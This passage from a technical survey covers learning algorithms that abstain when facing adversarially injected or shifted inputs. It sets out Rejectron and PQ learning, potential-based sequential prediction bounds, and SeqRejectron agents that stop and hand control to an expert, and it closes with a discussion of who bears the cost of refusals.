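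They solve this by training a first classifier, then running a separate detector on the inputs it labels yes and on those it labels no. Each half contains only one point from each pair, and a line can separate those. This method needs only a learner that tolerates errors in one direction, which is probably easier to build than the fully noise-tolerant learner Rejectron uses. Even so, PQ learning without assumptions about the distributions appears to be computationally hard for some simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives much faster algorithms for linear rules and decision trees when the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as the normal distribution for linear rules.

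In practice, the simple detector sometimes works. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lowercase letters. In one test, half of the inputs came from an opponent who found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. In another, half of the inputs were capitals. With a suitable cut-off, the detector kept both errors and refusals low in both tests. SelectiveNet, a leading method at the time that evaluates each input separately, had an error rate below 1% on the test with capitals but 77% on the test with copies.

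### Chosen inputs in an ordinary stream

Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs, but many systems must respond to each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposes a sequential version of the problem. In each round, an opponent either lets through a fresh ordinary input or injects one of its own. The learner answers yes or no, or abstains, and then sees the correct label but never finds out whether the opponent injected the input. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

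This accounting suits systems that return to a safe default when they abstain. For example, a processor can predict which branch a program will take and start work on it early. If it abstains, it waits, as it would have without predicting.

Without abstention, the opponent can force a mistake every time, even when the learner only has to find a threshold, by choosing inputs between the largest known no and the smallest known yes, where either label is still possible. A learner that abstains in this gap makes no mistakes. After n ordinary inputs, the next ordinary one falls in the gap with probability at most about 2/n. Over T rounds, the learner therefore wrongly abstains at most about 2 ln T times on average, or 28 times in a million rounds, however many inputs the opponent injects.

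Abstaining whenever the label is uncertain is too cautious for most classes. Suppose the inputs labeled yes form two separate intervals, and ordinary inputs almost never fall in the second. The learner can't rule out that the next input lies in the second interval, so it would keep abstaining on ordinary inputs labeled no. It needs to answer some uncertain inputs, preferably ones where a mistake would give it a lot of information.

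### Measuring what remains uncertain

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, solved this problem for a known ordinary distribution. Let V be the set of rules not yet ruled out, called the version space. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that the rules in V can still give every combination of labels to k fresh ordinary inputs. The remaining uncertainty is a weighted sum, called a potential:

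Θ(V) = ρ_0(V) + β · ρ_1(V) + β² · ρ_2(V) + … + β^d · ρ_d(V),

where ρ_0(V) is 1 as long as any rule remains. For each new input, the learner calculates what the potential would be if the label were yes and if it were no. If both values exceed three quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value.

For thresholds, the potential is 1 + βs, where s is the share of ordinary inputs whose label is still uncertain. Take β = 1,000,000 and suppose every label is uncertain at first. An input in the middle of the uncertain region would halve the potential whichever label it has, so the learner answers. If the answer is wrong, s falls by at least half. After 21 mistakes, s is below half a millionth and the potential is below 1.5. Even an input in the middle would now reduce the potential by less than a quarter, so the learner abstains. Ordinary inputs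 land in the uncertain region less than once in two million rounds.

In general, the potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, and each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. It never falls below 1, because the correct rule always remains in V. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

Wrongful refusals are rare. When a new input leaves both potentials large, many groups of k ordinary inputs must remain uncertain whichever label the new input has. Adding the new input to any of these groups makes an uncertain group of k + 1. If the new input is ordinary too, the average chance that the larger group is uncertain is ρ_{k+1}, and the potential gives this term β times as much weight as ρ_k. The probability of abstaining on an ordinary input is therefore at most 2/β.

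With β = T, the learner makes on the order of d log T mistakes and at most two wrongful refusals on average. For a million rounds, the limit on mistakes is 48 at d = 1 and 480 at d = 10. The result holds even against adaptive opponents. The 2023 algorithm of Goel and colleagues tracked one ρ_k at a time and could make up to d² log T mistakes and 6d wrongful refusals.

### When the ordinary distribution is unknown

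A learner that doesn't know the ordinary distribution can't calculate these probabilities. Estimating them from past inputs is unsafe because an opponent can send thousands of copies of one input whose label is already certain, which makes the average input look less uncertain than it is.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore count uncertain groups instead of estimating how common they are. A group of past inputs is uncertain if the labels of all the other inputs still allow every combination of labels within the group. Each uncertain group of size k contributes β^k to the new potential, where β is now a small number. Adding copies of a settled input does not change this total.

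The potential can now grow, but by at most a factor of 1 + β per round, while each mistake still reduces it by at least a quarter. The fraction of rounds with mistakes is therefore at most roughly proportional to β. The bound on abstentions comes from reordering the history so that each input in turn comes last. The learner would abstain on only about 2d/β of these last inputs. If the opponent is oblivious, the ordinary inputs are equally likely to have come in any order, so the chance of abstaining on the i-th one is at most about 2d/(βi).

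With a refinement that gives older inputs more weight, the learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) wrongful refusals, for any α the developer chooses with 0 ≤ α < 1. At d = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the developer can have 1,000 of each, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 wrongful refusals. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, earlier gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension, but their best balance was about 32,000 of each.

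No learner can beat the new trade-off on every class by more than a constant factor. The argument comes from Edelman and Goel (2026), *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*. Suppose a million rounds are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs come at random from a new set of 1,000, exactly one of which is labelled yes. One block, picked at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the opponent generates the other blocks in the same way. Since all blocks look alike, each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongful. Until the yes input has appeared, answering no to a new input is at least about as likely to be a mistake. With either choice, total error grows as √T. A learner who knew the ordinary distribution could recognise the ordinary block and refuse everything else without penalty.

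#### Adaptive opponents

The replay argument fails if the opponent reacts to earlier ordinary inputs, because reordering those inputs would also change what it injects. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by using a large collection of candidate predictors, at least one of which relies only on ordinary inputs. The learner gradually shifts weight towards the candidates that do well. Their proof also requires that a limited number of labelled examples can produce only a limited variety of version spaces, which is true for linear rules.

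The table ignores constants. The mistake limits hold in every run, while wrongful refusals are averages.

| Ordinary distribution | Opponent | Mistakes | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Adaptive | d log T | at most 2 |
| Unknown | Oblivious | T^α | d · T^(1−α) |
| Unknown, linear rules with p features | Adaptive | T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T | p⁵ · T^(1−α) · log⁵ T |
| Unknown, any class of finite VC dimension | Adaptive | open | open |

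The third row describes growth over very long streams. With two features and a million rounds, p⁵ log⁵ T is about 16 million, more than the number of rounds. For linear rules with two features, Edelman and Goel's method has a total error of about T^(2/3), or 10,000 at a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The computing time of all the general algorithms also typically grows exponentially with d, so they show what is possible but aren't practical for a developer to run on a language model.

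#### Labels hidden after a refusal

When a learner abstains, it may never receive the correct label. This makes no difference if the distribution of ordinary inputs is known, because the learner needs labels only after its mistakes, and it makes mistakes only when it answers.

If the distribution is unknown and a learner stores only the inputs it has answered, its history depends on its own choices, and the replay argument no longer applies. Blanchard and colleagues' learner instead keeps every input without its label, uses labels only after mistakes, and periodically restarts the version space. Against oblivious opponents, the trade-off stays the same up to constant factors, with at most about d log³ T additional refusals. The guarantee for adaptive opponents also still holds. This learner doesn't need to explore, whereas the online calibration method for hidden outcomes had to make deliberately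 inaccurate forecasts to learn anything.

### Compared with multicalibration

These guarantees cover invented inputs, which multicalibration on a fixed sample doesn't, but they assume much more about the outcomes. A single rule from a known class must give the correct label for every input, including those the opponent injects. Multicalibration allows noisy outcomes. If a model is right on 65% of legal questions and nothing in the wording separates its right answers from its wrong ones, a confidence of 65% is honest, but no rule fits the labels. Goldwasser and colleagues studied the case where even the best rule in the class is wrong on up to a share η of both training and test inputs. They proved that no learner can then guarantee to keep both its error and refusal rates below √(η/8), which is about 21% when η = 35%.

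An abstaining learner also outputs only a yes, a no or a refusal, so its user can't tell a near-certain yes from a doubtful one. Calibrated probabilities would be more useful to a lawyer deciding which answers to double-check, provided the questions resemble the calibration data.

Multicalibration limits average bias, which can be as large as α/γ on a selection that makes up a share γ of inputs. The sequential guarantees limit the number of mistakes, and that limit doesn't depend on how narrow the opponent's choices are. If the learner sees every label, a user who keeps sending the same question can cause only one mistake, because the learner then discards every rule that would repeat it. But a limit of 48 mistakes in a million rounds doesn't protect a user whose one important question is among the 48. The potential-based learner even answers some inputs because their labels are uncertain.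 Only learners that abstain whenever the label is uncertain avoid mistakes entirely, and they are practical for few classes besides thresholds.

### Agents that stop and hand over

When an agent makes a sequence of decisions, a bad early one can lead to situations it can't recover from. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert. The agent trains on recordings of the expert's situations and actions in one environment, and on recordings from a second environment that show the situations but not the actions, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands. It must rarely stop in the first environment, and in the second it must do nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

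The algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits all the recorded actions. It also picks a small set of other policies that fit them, which serve as validators. The agent follows the first policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. For example, a car trained on dry roads would stop in a blizzard if the validators no longer agreed on how to take a turn.

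A few validators are enough, by symmetry. If 19 validators and one rival policy come from the same distribution, the rival is the first to disagree with the agent's policy in at most one run in 20. The algorithm finds a way to choose validators so that this bound holds for any rival that fits the data, including the expert's own policy. If the total loss in a run is bounded, the number of recordings needed grows as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the length of the run. For a 100-step task, applying Rejectron separately at each step would require about 10,000 times as many.

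Handing over to the expert isn't safe if the agent has already created a situation that nobody can rescue. Goel, Pei and Wang therefore also compare the total cost when the agent starts and the expert takes over to the total cost when the expert does everything. Their guarantee covers this comparison, which includes later damage from the agent's early actions. If the expert's actions are partly random, at least about 1/ε³ labelled recordings are necessary, and the best known method may need 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.1, these are 1,000 and 100,000 recordings, before multiplying by a factor for the complexity of the policies.

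The method requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, so it can't prepare an agent for conditions nobody has recorded. How often the agent stops there also depends on its own behaviour, because its actions can lead it into unfamiliar situations before any validator disagrees.

### Who bears the cost of refusals?

These theorems limit how often a model abstains on ordinary inputs, but they don't penalize abstaining on an opponent's inputs. In practice, those abstentions often cause problems. If a content moderation system sends every refused image to human reviewers, an opponent can flood them with strange images and delay the review of everything else.

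An opponent can also influence which ordinary inputs the learner refuses. In the threshold example, the learner refused everything from 0.43 up to 0.46 only because the opponent had placed 30 test inputs there. Without them, it would have refused nothing. In the sequential version with an unknown distribution, the guarantee against refusal is weakest for the earliest inputs. At d = 1 and β = 0.001, the limit on the chance of refusing the i-th ordinary input is about 2,000/i, so the learner may refuse all of the first 2,000.

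The limit on refusals is an average over ordinary inputs, so it weakens for small groups in the same way as the bound α/γ. At ε = 1%, the learner could refuse every input from a group that makes up 1% of ordinary inputs. Limiting refusals in that group to 5% would require ε = 0.05%, which takes about 4 million × d training inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph and were very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training images showed mostly light-skinned people. A system that abstained on those faces would make fewer errors but would still serve dark-skinned people worse. Abstaining might also give the developer an excuse not to collect better data. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse training images in such cases, or not using machine learning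 at all. A developer who uses abstention can at least measure each group's refusal rate on held-out ordinary inputs, which requires no labels.
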